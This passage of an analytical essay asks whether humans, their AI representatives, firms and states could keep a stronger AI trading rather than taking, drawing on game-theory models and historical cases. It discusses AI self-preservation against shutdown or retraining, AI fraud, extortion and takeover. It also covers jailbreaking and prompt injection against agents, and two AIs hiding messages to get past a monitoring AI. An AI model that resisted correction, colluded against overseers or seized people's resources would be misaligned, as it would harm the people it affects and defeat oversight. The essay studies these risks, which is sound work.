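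Krier suggests that governments or charities could pay for basic agents for those who can't afford them, as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. They could also hand out vouchers, as Sweden does for schools, or computing credits. He would fund agents generously for healthcare, education and democratic decisions, but not for parking disputes. He also considers instead giving everyone the same allowance and letting them choose how to spend it. He expects the cost to fall quickly, and there is some evidence for this in current prices. Amazon's Ergo costs a tenth as much as the closed models it trails, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*.

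Krier also observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison with agents is only partly convincing, because a cheap agent may lose out when bargaining with an expensive one, whereas any phone can call any other. A reader on the Cosmos Institute's website objected that a world of contracts might still favour those with better agents, and that AI systems might differ in intelligence much more than people do. Publicly funded agents would let people make many small trades that they now go without, but whether those people would get a fair share depends on how good their agents are compared with the agents they deal with.

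Sharp and colleagues discuss a stronger version called "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others had better ones. They leave open whether a government should run such an agent or subsidise private ones, and warn that a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition. A single public agent would have another drawback when dealing with an advanced AI, because any trick that fooled it would work on everyone it represented.

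Having an agent also doesn't guarantee that the other side will deal with it. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) describe how online platforms block their users' agents or secretly give them worse service. A standard emerging from Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity requires an agent to have the platform's permission as well as the user's. Pattison and colleagues argue that people entitled to use a service should normally be free to send an agent. An advanced AI that wanted cheap, reliable trade would have good reason to accept representatives, but one that hoped to exploit people might insist on talking to them directly.

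### When the counterpart is far stronger

The experiments cover a narrow range of ability. Zhu and colleagues tested six versions of one model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest, and found that larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers. Extending that trend to a counterpart far more capable than any existing model would be risky. The weaker side's losses might level off in simple deals but suddenly get much worse in complicated ones.

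Suppose a person would do a job for as little as $8 and an AI would pay up to $20 for it, leaving $12 to divide. If the person's AI representative bargained as well as the buyer, they might agree on $14, which would give each side $6. A far stronger buyer might work out the person's limit and pay $8.01. The person would gain almost nothing, but greater bargaining skill could not push the price below $8 as long as the representative refused to go lower.

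An outcome like this would be unfair, but it wouldn't stop the AI from trading. The AI's share of the gains, *G*, would almost double, from $6 to $11.99, and its transaction costs, *C*, would still be low, because a weak representative also replies quickly and can agree terms on the spot. A weak representative might therefore make an AI more willing to trade while leaving the representative's principal with little of the gains.

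A price limit protects the principal only if the representative understands the deal. Suppose the representative must get at least $8 for a job but misses a hidden cost of $50, which brings the job's real cost to $58. If it accepts $14, it stays within the limit, but the principal loses $44.

If the AI hid that cost on purpose, it committed fraud, which counts as taking rather than trading. The easier a representative is to fool, the larger the AI's net gain from taking (*T*).

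*Project Deal* could not test this danger, because none of its agents had a reason to cheat. Anthropic itself warns that agents in a real economy might face "jailbreaking", which gets a model to reveal information it should keep private, and "prompt injection", which hides instructions in the material a model reads. A far stronger AI might also use tricks that no current model would find, so tests between two current models would not reveal them.

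Principals could protect themselves by keeping deals simple. A child who has mastered noughts and crosses can draw with any opponent, because the game leaves nothing more to discover. Similarly, no buyer can out-haggle a seller who posts a fixed price, demands payment in advance and never negotiates. The seller would lose some deals that negotiating could have saved. This approach suits routine sales of computing time or data, where a person knows exactly what they are giving up. It offers much less protection to someone buying an unfamiliar technology from the AI.

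## Could humans with aligned AI keep their share of influence against unaligned AI?

Besides negotiating for people, aligned AI could run businesses, laboratories and defences on their behalf. Humans might then stay rich enough to be worth trading with and strong enough that robbing them would be dangerous. For that to last, their AI would have to gain wealth and power about as fast as an unaligned rival did.

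The best-known argument that they could comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI can use to gain influence, humans with aligned AI and similar resources can use an equivalent one and gain about as much. If so, humans should end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The name comes from game theory, where a "strategy-stealing" argument shows that in some symmetrical games the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could use the same plan.

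### Ninety-nine groups against one

Christiano's argument relies on a proof in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which studies contests over a fixed total. Every player picks an action, and the rules divide the total among the players. The rules are symmetric, so a player's share depends on everyone's actions, not on the player's identity.

Suppose there are 100 players: one unaligned AI and 99 groups of humans with aligned AI. The unaligned AI picks its action at random, with some set of odds. If each human group picks independently using the same odds, all 100 players are in the same position, so each can expect 1% of the total and the humans together can expect 99%. A better strategy wouldn't give the unaligned AI a larger share, because the human groups would use it too. More generally, Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players,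 for any whole number *k* above 1, can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total if it knows its opponents' strategy. The human groups don't need a shared secret plan. This matters because the unaligned AI could probably spy on 99% of the world more easily than the world could spy on it.

Smaller majorities get a weaker guarantee. A coalition with 60% of the players can be sure of only half the total, and a commenter on Taylor's post showed that some games allow no better guarantee. In one, five people each pick red or blue. Those who pick the more popular colour each pay a dollar, and the others share the money. Two players who agree to pick different colours will always win at least 50 cents in total from the other three. If the game is rescaled so that the players divide a fixed total, the other three get at most half of it.

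Taylor also doubts that copying would be easy in practice. The best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as a player's location, so the humans would need to copy how their rival chooses a plan based on its circumstances. She does not know how they could infer this from the rival's actions.

### Copying a plan without seeing it

Christiano's assumption is about "flexible influence", such as money, land and computers, which its owner can decide how to use later. Humans need this kind of influence because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips will also want money and computers first. Christiano argues that an aligned AI can therefore follow the same plan but keep the money itself. Humans can also copy a plan that relies on favouring allies, as long as their values are at least as common as their rival's.

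*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares humanity to a hedge fund with $1 million that accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. The hedge fund could split its remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000 and have each invest as the competitor does. This fails if the competitor hides its methods, or if it uses machine learning and the nine funds have no engineers who could do the same.

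Christiano expects aligned AI to find good plans by the same methods its unaligned rival uses, rather than by watching the rival and copying it. Copying could come too late, as one commenter on his post illustrated with a slow gunfighter who resolves to copy his opponent's strategy of shooting first after he has already been shot. But two equally capable AIs with the same information should come up with equally good plans, even if neither sees the other's. So secrecy matters less than it does for hedge funds, and the capability of the humans' representatives matters a great deal.

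### What a majority could not copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that nobody manages to build aligned AI, which would leave the 99 groups with no representatives to send. One reader wondered how the world could reach a split of 99 to 1, since unaligned AI would probably end up with most of the resources if developers deployed AI before learning to align it. The split makes more sense if most developers succeed at aligning their AI, while a few make a mistake or build unaligned AI on purpose.

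Even an AI that serves humans perfectly has to protect their fragile bodies. A rival that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people need. Aligned AI could threaten the rival's power stations and chip factories in return, so humans wouldn't necessarily be more exposed. Christiano thinks that, as a last resort, aligned AI could put people into storage and revive them later, though he expects this almost certainly won't be necessary.

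If a representative does whatever its principal wants, a rival can also redirect it by changing what the principal wants. People could guard against this by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but few would accept living that way. A simple ideology such as "make the universe as complex as possible" may persuade people more easily than subtle values do, which would give its supporters a strategy that nobody else can copy. Christiano considers this threat to people's values more important than the physical dangers, partly because it could start before AI is very powerful.

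Threats are even harder to copy. Suppose 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% want the world to survive, so they can't credibly make the same threat. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is but can imagine it being a big deal. If it is, an AI with few resources could still have a large *T* (net gain from taking), because extortion is a form of taking.

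An example from a later online debate shows how the more cautious side can lose even when both sides have the same weapons. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, wait or attack. An attacker has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both sides. If A waits, B has the same options, and if both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

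B would attack if it got the chance, since attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it and waiting only 1.5. For A, waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, attacking 1.8, and surrendering 2. So A surrenders, purely because it cares what happens to the world if it loses. The example violates Taylor's assumption of a fixed total, since the two sides can destroy what they are competing for.

A surprise attack would also break the symmetry, because its victims may not survive to copy it. One commenter thought that with today's weapons, a hidden group with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of defeating everyone else. Another reader thought there was around an 80% chance that defence beats attack in space. Both figures are guesses, but the assumption depends heavily on how attack compares with defence, because if attack is much easier, even 99% of the resources may not protect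 their holders.

Unaligned AIs might also cooperate with one another better than people do. If their goals are easy to write down, they could merge those goals into an explicit compromise and act together, while 99 human groups disagreed about who should control what. Christiano expects this to be a limited problem, because the unaligned AIs would gain only the extra efficiency of a larger coalition, and humans already have fairly good ways of managing shared resources.

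### Spending and slower growth

People want many things besides influence over the distant future. Suppose humans invest a tenth of their 99% and spend the rest on living well, while the AI invests its whole 1%. Humans then have 9.9 units invested and the AI has 1, so the AI holds about 9% of the total invested. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss and suggests that a majority could recover some of it by taxing savers.

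Slower growth does more damage because its effect compounds. If human-owned resources start at 99 times the unaligned AI's and grow *d* percentage points a year more slowly, the two will be equal after 100 × ln(99)/*d* years, assuming continuous compounding.

| Growth gap (percentage points a year) | Years to parity, starting from 99 to 1 | Years to parity if humans invest only a tenth |
|---|---|---|
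| 0.1 | 4,600 | 2,300 |
| 1 | 460 | 230 |
| 10 | 46 | 23 |

With a gap of one percentage point, the AI would hold 99% after about 920 years. A government could cancel the gap by taxing the AI's wealth at 1% a year, if it were able to collect the tax.

A representative that is a few months behind its rival can still grow as fast. Suppose both sides' resources double every year, but the humans follow the same path four months later. The delay reduces their lead once, from 99:1 to about 79:1, and the lead then stays there. If resources doubled every month, the same delay would reduce it to about 6:1 and leave the unaligned AI with 14% of the total. So humans can keep most of their share despite a steady lag, unless growth is extremely fast or the rival uses its head start to attack.

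The way humans run their AI could cause a lasting growth gap. Waiting for human approval takes time, and organisations have limited mandates. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that aligned AI may belong to companies, police forces or armies whose leaders have no authority or no wish to settle other planets. An unaligned rival without those limits could keep expanding while the humans' AI guarded what it already had.

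A gap could also come from differences in what each side values. In a simple model from the same online debate, two sides each own half of one galaxy and can burn some of it to compete for a second. Each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it burns. If both value the two galaxies equally, each burns half of what it owns and they split the second one evenly. If one side instead cares only about expanding and burns everything, the best response for the other side, which still values both galaxies equally, is to burn about two fifths of what it owns. That wins it only 29% of the second galaxy. It could win half by burning everything too, but it would then lose its whole share of the first galaxy.

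Humans could lose most of their share of influence without becoming poor. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models how large a share of resources humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, a tenth is enough. If humans started with 99% of resources and their holdings grew one percentage point a year more slowly than the AI's, their share would fall to a tenth after about 680 years. But they would then hold only a small minority of resources, and nothing in these growth rates would stop the AI from taking the rest.

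### Wei Dai's objection

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, objected that a representative might lose because it respects its principal. People make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist. An aligned AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than a rival that plans for the long term with superhuman skill, and the rival can also exploit them. Failing to understand a complicated strategy is one of these mistakes, so a representative that waits for its principal to understand cannot use the strategies that matter most.

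Dai gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. Knowing that the opponent is taking better positions doesn't help the person. The only remedy is to let an AI that plays to win choose every move, whatever the person thinks of its choices. Dai saw a fundamental tension between handing over decisions in this way and "corrigibility", which roughly means that an AI stays under human control and accepts correction.

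Christiano replied that Dai had too narrow an idea of what the principal would ask for. He meant something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to "start a car company", with the principal staying in control of the results. The AI would follow the principal's "preferences-on-reflection", or roughly what they would want if they thought it through and understood what the AI understands. If the principal would agree that rivals were collecting more useful resources, the AI should collect those resources too, even if the principal never worked out why they were useful.

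Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writings described AI that follows much narrower wishes, such as what a user would approve of or tell it to do. Christiano said those were steps in a training process, and that the AI people finally used would learn from a system even smarter than itself. Dai then pointed out that an AI that follows preferences on reflection would resist being switched off if it believed, even wrongly, that the person doing so would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people might want, as a safeguard, to require an AI to always obey such corrections, even when they would prefer on reflection that it didn't.

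The reply works well when people can check whether their goals were met. For example, someone might insist on keeping their savings in cash. A representative that follows this instruction literally will fall further behind a rival that invests every year. One that does what the person would want after learning about inflation will invest the money. The person can later check the account and withdraw the money without having to understand each investment.

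It works less well when people can't judge the result. If a representative says that an obscure mining claim will be decisive in thirty years, its principal can approve the purchase on trust or refuse it and perhaps fall behind. Everyone can see who won a chess game, but nobody can be sure midway through a long strategic contest which side has more flexible influence. Christiano's reply shows how an AI could serve people and still plan as well as its rival, but not how people could tell that AI from one that is wrong about what they would want. The argument therefore depends on how reliable representatives are. The safeguard Christiano suggests would help people correct a mistaken AI, but it would also let them overrule a reliable one when it was right, which is the disadvantage Dai described.

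### How good an approximation?

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but that it is close enough for people to act as if it were and then study the exceptions. He adds that a large majority needn't rely on copying, since it can stop a minority from doing something harmful. But one reader found the post and its list of exceptions persuasive evidence that the assumption is mostly false, and another would have ended the post by calling the assumption "more-or-less totally false".

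Part of this disagreement is about which failures matter. Humans who started with 99% of influence could withstand heavy spending or a delay of a few months, and they would have centuries to notice and correct a small growth gap. They could not recover from a successful surprise attack, and they might lose half their influence in an afternoon to a credible threat to destroy the world. Christiano's approximation therefore seems reasonable for peaceful competition over resources but much weaker for conflict. It also seems weaker the faster AI makes the economy grow, because faster growth allows larger growth gaps.

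Several works published in 2026 study the danger that the humans' AI may not stay aligned, which Christiano's list treats only indirectly. In Lo and Zhao (2026), *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, an aligned AI gives up some of its resources to serve humans, while a "self-directed" AI spends everything on replicating itself. The self-directed AI therefore spreads faster unless something makes up for the resources the aligned AI gives up. Under Christiano's plan, aligned AI could delay most of this spending by gathering influence first and using it for humans later. People would still need food and shelter in the meantime, but if supporting them slowed the aligned AI's growth by only 0.1 percentage points a year, the self-directed AI would take 4,600 years to reach parity.

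Even if AI needed few resources to support humans, that wouldn't by itself favour aligned AI, because any AI that relies on humans can benefit when they prosper, including AI that did nothing to help. Lo and Zhao find that aligned AI can still win out if humans reward it specifically. Copies of the same AI share software and computers, so they tend to fail together. If people choose to restart the AI that served them well, serving people works as a kind of insurance against such failures. The insurance loses its value if people can't tell which AI served them, or if AI learns to restart itself.

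*Interactive Alignment* (2026) simulates populations of AI agents that trade and expand, all of which start out sharing resources with humans. When the agents' values can drift, selfish variants that give humans less soon replace the simple altruists. Mohseni reaches a similar result mathematically. If AI variants that keep more for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only as long as misaligned variants reliably suffer some loss, such as developers retiring them or customers leaving.

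These models assume that less aligned variants keep appearing. Software can be copied exactly, so a developer who tested every new version might keep drift much slower than it is among living things. But Lo and Zhao note that the people who check on AI bear the burden while everyone shares the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others. In their model, when the benefits are shared equally, natural selection favours the humans who don't check.

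## Can firms and states give a stronger AI reason to trade rather than take?

When everyone would rather leave the checking to someone else, people can pay a firm or a state to do it for them. Firms and states can also make theft less profitable, which representatives mostly cannot.

Suppose an AI steals $50 from each of 1,000 people, and it would cost $20,000 to trace the theft and recover the money. No victim would spend that much to get $50 back, but a state acting for all of them would, because it would recover $50,000. A state or large firm that expects to deal with the AI for decades may also punish a theft at a loss to discourage later ones, while someone who deals with the AI only once would gain nothing by doing so.

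### A game of trade or theft

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI that doesn't care about humans but needs zinc that they own. It can buy the zinc at the market price or steal it. If it steals, the humans can accept the loss, or they can pay to recover the zinc and punish the AI. They might fine it, limit its electricity or computing, cut off its internet access, or keep its security deposit.

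Thompson specifies only how each side ranks the outcomes. The following numbers are one example that fits his rankings.

| Outcome | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI buys the zinc | 4 | 3 |
| AI steals it and humans do nothing | 10 | −8 |
| AI steals it and humans punish the theft | −5 | minus the cost of punishing |

The AI moves first, so it has to predict how the humans would respond. They will punish a theft only if doing so costs them less than the 8 they would otherwise lose. If punishing costs 5, they would do it, so the AI expects −5 from stealing and buys the zinc instead, which gives the AI 4 and the humans 3. If punishing costs 12, they would let the theft go, so the AI steals, gaining 10 while the humans lose 8. Thompson adds that people might sensibly put up with some thefts by AI, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too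 much.

In this game, punishment always succeeds. If some thefts went unpunished, the AI would still buy the zinc as long as the humans punished more than 40% of them. Cheaper trade can make up for some weakness in policing. If representatives made trade cheap enough that buying was worth 7 to the AI, punishing just over 20% of thefts would be enough.

### If humans could not punish the AI

Thompson next considers an AI too strong for any government to punish. People might still be able to move. In this version, several equally strong AIs each control an area. If the local AI takes everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival's area. The local AI can avoid this by "skimming", or taking little enough that people don't move their production.

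Suppose the AI could take everything and get 10 this year but only 2 in each later year, or skim 6 every year. Let *δ* be the value it places today on one unit of income next year. It skims if

*δ* × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6,

which means that *δ* must be at least 0.5. The left side is what stealing costs the AI next year, seen from today, and the right side is what it gains immediately.

A firm with offices in several areas could move its orders and data more easily than a family could move house, but nobody can move a mine. Moving helps only if a rival AI would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc. If the AIs agreed to take equally large amounts, people would gain nothing by moving.

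A single AI with no rivals might still choose not to take everything. If it did, people would have little reason to produce more, so it would do better to "tax" them each year and leave them enough to keep working. The same condition applies as for skimming. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, because software can run indefinitely from backups. He compares it to an autocrat who lives off subjects' taxes, and says the same reasoning applies if the AI enslaves people, so avoiding his worst outcome would not mean that people lived well.

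Whether it skims or taxes, the AI takes a limited amount and gives nothing in return, so it isn't trading. Buying would always be worth less to it than taking.

Trade returns in Thompson's last case, in which the AI has only one chance to take from people. If they have produced a large stock of zinc, the AI steals it. If they have made only enough to live on, there is little to steal, but the AI could pay them now for zinc they will make later. Suppose getting the zinc immediately is worth 6 to the AI, and it could get 3 by leaving people alone and doing something else. It pays in advance if the delay reduces the zinc's value by no more than half. A less patient AI leaves them alone, and they remain poor.

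### Trading with bandits

Thompson takes this idea of payment in advance from *Trading with Bandits* (2007), in which the economist Peter Leeson studied west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Villages in the interior supplied ivory, beeswax and wild rubber to European exporters on the coast. Middlemen carried goods between them in caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people.

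These middlemen were themselves the stronger and more dangerous party. They were the villages' only source of guns and seldom supplied any. They could rob a village and escape to the coast, while the villagers rarely travelled far. A boycott would not have stopped a caravan from coming back to steal again.

According to Leeson, villagers protected themselves by keeping few goods in stock and trading on credit. Traders paid first, often in cloth, alcohol or tobacco, and then waited months or years while the villagers hunted elephants or gathered rubber. The villagers used up these payments quickly, so the traders could not easily take them back. The debt also gave traders a reason to keep the villagers alive and protect them from other caravans.

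Credit gave less protection to villages whose wealth was in slaves and livestock, because raiders could take these immediately. The historical record fits this explanation. Such credit was rare in the first half of the nineteenth century, when slaves were a larger part of the trade, and became common after Angola banned slave trading in 1836. But the evidence comes mainly from the reports of about 20 European travellers, and traders may also have offered credit for ordinary commercial reasons.

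Villages that could not hide their wealth also charged traders a fee, or tribute, for permission to trade. Suppose robbing a village is worth 5 to a caravan, while trading on credit is worth 8 when the goods arrive. A patient caravan that discounts the delayed goods by a quarter values the trade at 6, so it would pay up to 1 in tribute. An impatient caravan that discounts them by half values the trade at 4 and robs the village. Leeson argues that tribute from patient traders helped cover losses from robberies. Village chiefs usually collected it, since they controlled access to the producers. A villager acting alone would have struggled to charge a fee if neighbours traded without one.

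In trade with an advanced AI, people's future work and data would be like ivory that nobody has collected yet. Their land, power stations and computers would be more like livestock, which selling on credit did little to protect. An AI that could force people to work would not need to pay for their future work either. If one firm were a country's only source of advanced AI, it could have the kind of power over people that the middlemen had over villages without guns.

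### What if people are worth less than their land?

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and it is short-sighted. This follows from his assumptions, one of which is that the AI wants what people produce. If it didn't, it would lose nothing when they left or stopped working, and it would have no reason to tax their output or leave them the land they live on.

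Thompson expects the AI to want human output because of comparative advantage. But the AI might have a cheaper source of zinc than people, which is the weakness Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out. Yudkowsky estimates that an AI that had enclosed the Sun would give up about one part in two billion of its income by letting sunlight through to Earth, which is like Bernard Arnault giving up $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Nobody could get $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo, even if he would get $77 worth of enjoyment from it, because he can buy one elsewhere for far less.

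A patient AI might be especially willing to replace people, whereas in Thompson's model patience protects them. Suppose an AI gets 6 a year by taxing people, but could instead clear them off their land at a one-off cost of 5 and earn 7 a year from its own machines. If it valued each year's income at half the previous year's, it would keep taxing them. If it valued each year's income at more than 80% of the previous year's, it would replace them, because the extra 1 a year would more than repay the cost of clearing the land.

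Punishment is the only one of these protections that could work on an AI with no use for people, because it gives the AI a reason not to steal, whatever it wants to take. But people would also lose this protection first as the AI became stronger.

### Civilisation as a superintelligence

Humans could keep the ability to punish an AI by preventing any single AI from becoming stronger than everyone else combined. Allison Duettmann (2024) proposes technologies for this purpose in *Gaming the Future*, which updates a book she wrote with Mark Miller and Christine Peterson. *Welcome New Players*, a Foresight Institute chapter from the original book, describes civilisation as an existing superintelligence that combines the abilities of people and institutions to solve problems none of them could solve alone. The chapter argues that civilisation also serves its members because they increasingly deal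 with one another voluntarily, and people tend to agree only to exchanges they expect to benefit from.

The book proposes bringing AIs into this system instead of building one supreme AI and hoping it has the right values. As long as each AI was a small part of the world, it would have an interest in upholding rules that let it benefit from everyone else's work. AIs could also restrain one another, as the branches of government do under the US Constitution. Foresight Institute's chapter concedes that this arrangement could fail if one participant grew until it was nearly as large as the rest of the world.

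One reader replied that voluntary interaction has been great for humans but not for orangutans. Orangutans can do things that humans can't, yet they contribute nothing to human society, and humans have pushed them aside. The same reader argued that voluntary trades with a superintelligent AI could leave people worse off because people make systematic mistakes about what is good for them. To spot the harmful trades, someone would have to work out what is good for people, which is a large part of the alignment problem that this approach was meant to avoid.

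The comparison with orangutans overlooks that humans can negotiate and sign contracts, and that they already own the land and computers that AIs would want. Foresight Institute's chapter also argues that humans, unlike other animals, have a chance to set the rules before more powerful minds arrive. The argument about mistakes is harder to answer, because a representative could warn its principal against bad deals only if it understood the principal's interests better than the principal did.

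### Conquest despite trade

Sceptics of trade with AI often cite the European conquest of the Americas. Native Americans could negotiate and sign treaties, and they owned land that the newcomers wanted. Europeans could buy large areas of it for small quantities of manufactured goods, but they often seized it instead. One sceptic allowed that communication might be easier with AI, since humans and AIs would share a language. But easier communication would not necessarily have protected people from an invader who had little to lose from war.

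In North America, trade and war were common at different times. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* summarises a 1994 article by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, who found that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830. As the frontier moved west, war became the main way to settle disputes. According to The American Conservative, they explained the choice by the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Better weapons lowered the cost of fighting for the side that had them, and clear land rights lowered the cost of negotiating.

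A standing army made fighting cheaper for American settlers. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that before the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The United States then set up a standing army during its war with Mexico. Suppose some land is worth $100 to settlers, who can buy it for $40 or fight a war that costs them $70. They gain $60 by buying and $30 by fighting, so they buy. If a national army covers $60 of the war's cost, they gain $90 by fighting, so they fight instead.

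Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the US government used its military strength to pay less for land it bought through treaties. An AI might likewise pay very little to people who knew it could take what they were selling.

The United States also changed the law as its power grew. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021) reports that the early republic recognised Indigenous nations as sovereign, but that over the nineteenth century its courts, Congress, presidents and army changed the rules to give settlers more land. US treaties with these nations ranged from exchanges that benefited both sides to outright theft.

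This history suggests that AIs could respect one another's property and still take what belongs to humans. Carlos and colleagues found that settlers' property rights grew stronger while Indigenous property rights grew weaker. An AI that could influence lawmakers might even be able to take human property legally. These points weaken an argument, suggested in an online debate, that AIs would respect human property because they would want their own to be secure. Under that argument, each AI would also avoid setting a precedent for robbing the weak, because it would one day be obsolete itself.

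### Slow states and fast AIs

A state also has to act quickly enough for its threats to matter. While a court spends a year reaching a verdict, a much faster AI could hide what it stole or prepare its escape. It might also invent new kinds of fraud faster than a legislature could ban them.

A punishment deters less if it arrives late, even if it is certain to arrive. In the zinc example, the AI buys only if it gives the punishment more than 40% of the weight it would give a certain and immediate one. Suppose humans punish 60% of thefts, but so slowly that the AI discounts the punishment by 40%. The AI then gives the punishment only 36% of that weight (60% of 60%), so it steals.

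Some of this slowness is deliberate. Foresight Institute's chapter argues that the US Constitution gave up speed and efficiency to reduce more serious risks. A government with the power to shut down a dangerous AI immediately, without a judge's approval, could also use that power to shut down a newspaper.

A state could avoid some of the delay by enforcing its rules quickly, even if it still debated them slowly. For example, it could make an AI pay a deposit before trading and let software seize the deposit if the AI missed a payment. This would work for violations that a computer can recognise, but a court would still have to decide whether an unfamiliar financial product was a fraud. An advanced AI would probably prefer to cheat in ways that required a trial.

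### When AI enforces the rules

States could respond by using AI as investigators, judges and police. In the zinc example, this might lower the cost of punishing a theft from 12 to 5. At that cost, humans would punish a theft, so the AI would buy the zinc rather than steal it. But the state would then rely on another powerful AI, which would also have to choose between serving people and taking from them.

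The thief could bribe the enforcer. It gains 10 from an unpunished theft and only 4 from buying, so it could offer up to 6 to be left alone. To prevent this, the state would have to make the expected penalty for accepting a bribe greater than 6, which requires some way of catching enforcers who accept one. According to Foresight Institute's chapter, James Madison described a similar problem in designing the US Constitution: a government must be able to control the people it governs and must also be made to control itself.

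Using one AI to watch another helps only if they don't cooperate against the humans. The chapter describes an experiment in which an AI had inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. It hid the information in a remark about clouds on the horizon, which people found cryptic but another AI understood. AIs might also make firmer agreements with each other than humans can, for instance by proving how their code will behave. Such an agreement could disable the police and remove the competition that gives people somewhere to flee in Thompson's model.

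A state also can't simply make its enforcer stronger than every other AI. According to Foresight Institute's chapter, a country has reason to attack first if it expects a rival to control an AI capable of taking over the world, even if its fear is mistaken. A safer arrangement might use several enforcers from different developers, each too weak to defeat the rest combined, with humans controlling their electricity. The humans would still need to notice a betrayal and cut the power before the enforcers could stop them.

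## How could promises between humans and an AI be made credible?

States can punish an AI for stealing, but trade also depends on promises, because the two sides of a deal rarely deliver at the same time. An AI might point out a flaw in a company's security today in return for a promise of computing time next year. Once the company knew about the flaw, it could save money by breaking its promise. An AI that expected this would keep quiet, even though both sides would have gained from the exchange.

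Representatives can find partners and agree terms easily, but they can't by themselves make either side keep its word. An AI has no legal right to sue anyone who cheats it, and humans can't reliably tell what an AI intends. If one side later becomes much stronger, it may no longer have to honour terms it accepted when it was weaker. These problems make enforcement the hardest transaction cost to reduce. If an AI thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that a promised payment will arrive, humans have to promise ten times as much as they would to an AI that trusted them.

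### Why each side might attack first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law makes violent conflict between humans and a capable AI more likely. The law treats an AI as its developer's property, so the developer may delete or retrain it at will. If the AI has goals of its own, the developer has good reason to replace it with one that shares more of the developer's goals. The AI then has reason to resist. It also has reason to disable humans in general, since governments would probably take the developer's side.

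Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can either attack (try to disable the other permanently) or leave the other alone. Each cell gives the humans' payoff and then the AI's. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

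If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma.

Threatening to punish the AI would change little, because it already expects humans to switch it off. If the two sides signed a contract not to attack each other, and one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. Humans could also give AIs a legal right not to be shut down, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that an AI would rely on it, because humans would lose about as much from the right as the AI gained and would be tempted to withdraw it later.

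### Many small trades

They propose instead that AIs should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time and go to court if it didn't receive that time. Property rights would let it keep what it earned, and the right to sue over harm would stop people from extorting work from the AI by threatening to destroy it. A court can handle a dispute over one vaccine much more easily than a dispute over a war.

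In the model, each trade earns both sides 3, and they can keep trading indefinitely. Attacking a peaceful opponent earns 5,000 but ends trade for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which makes trading the better choice. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved one side rapidly outgrowing its need for the other.

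In the model, an attacker loses everything it earned from earlier trades, which makes trade look more protective than it would be. A real AI that attacked after 1,667 trades would keep much of what it had bought. Past trades would do little to deter it, so it would hold back only if it expected at least 1,667 more trades.

Each side also has to believe that the other will keep the peace. Let *V* be the total value of future trade to each side and *p* the chance that the other side trades instead of attacking. Trading is then worth *pV*, and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better when

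*p* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

An AI would have to be 99.9% sure that humans would not attack if *V* is 5,001, but only 17% sure if *V* is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that both sides might still attack out of fear, and suggest granting the rights early to reduce this risk. While AIs are weak, humans could make them work for nothing, so paying them would be a costly way to show that humans intend to trade.

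### When humans have less to sell

One objection is that an AI will need less from humans as it improves. Suppose the first trade is worth 3 to the AI and each later one is worth a fixed fraction *s* less than the one before. Even if trade goes on forever, its total value is 3/*s*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *s* is below 0.06%. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the last, the total never passes 3,000, so an AI that expects no resistance does better by attacking immediately.

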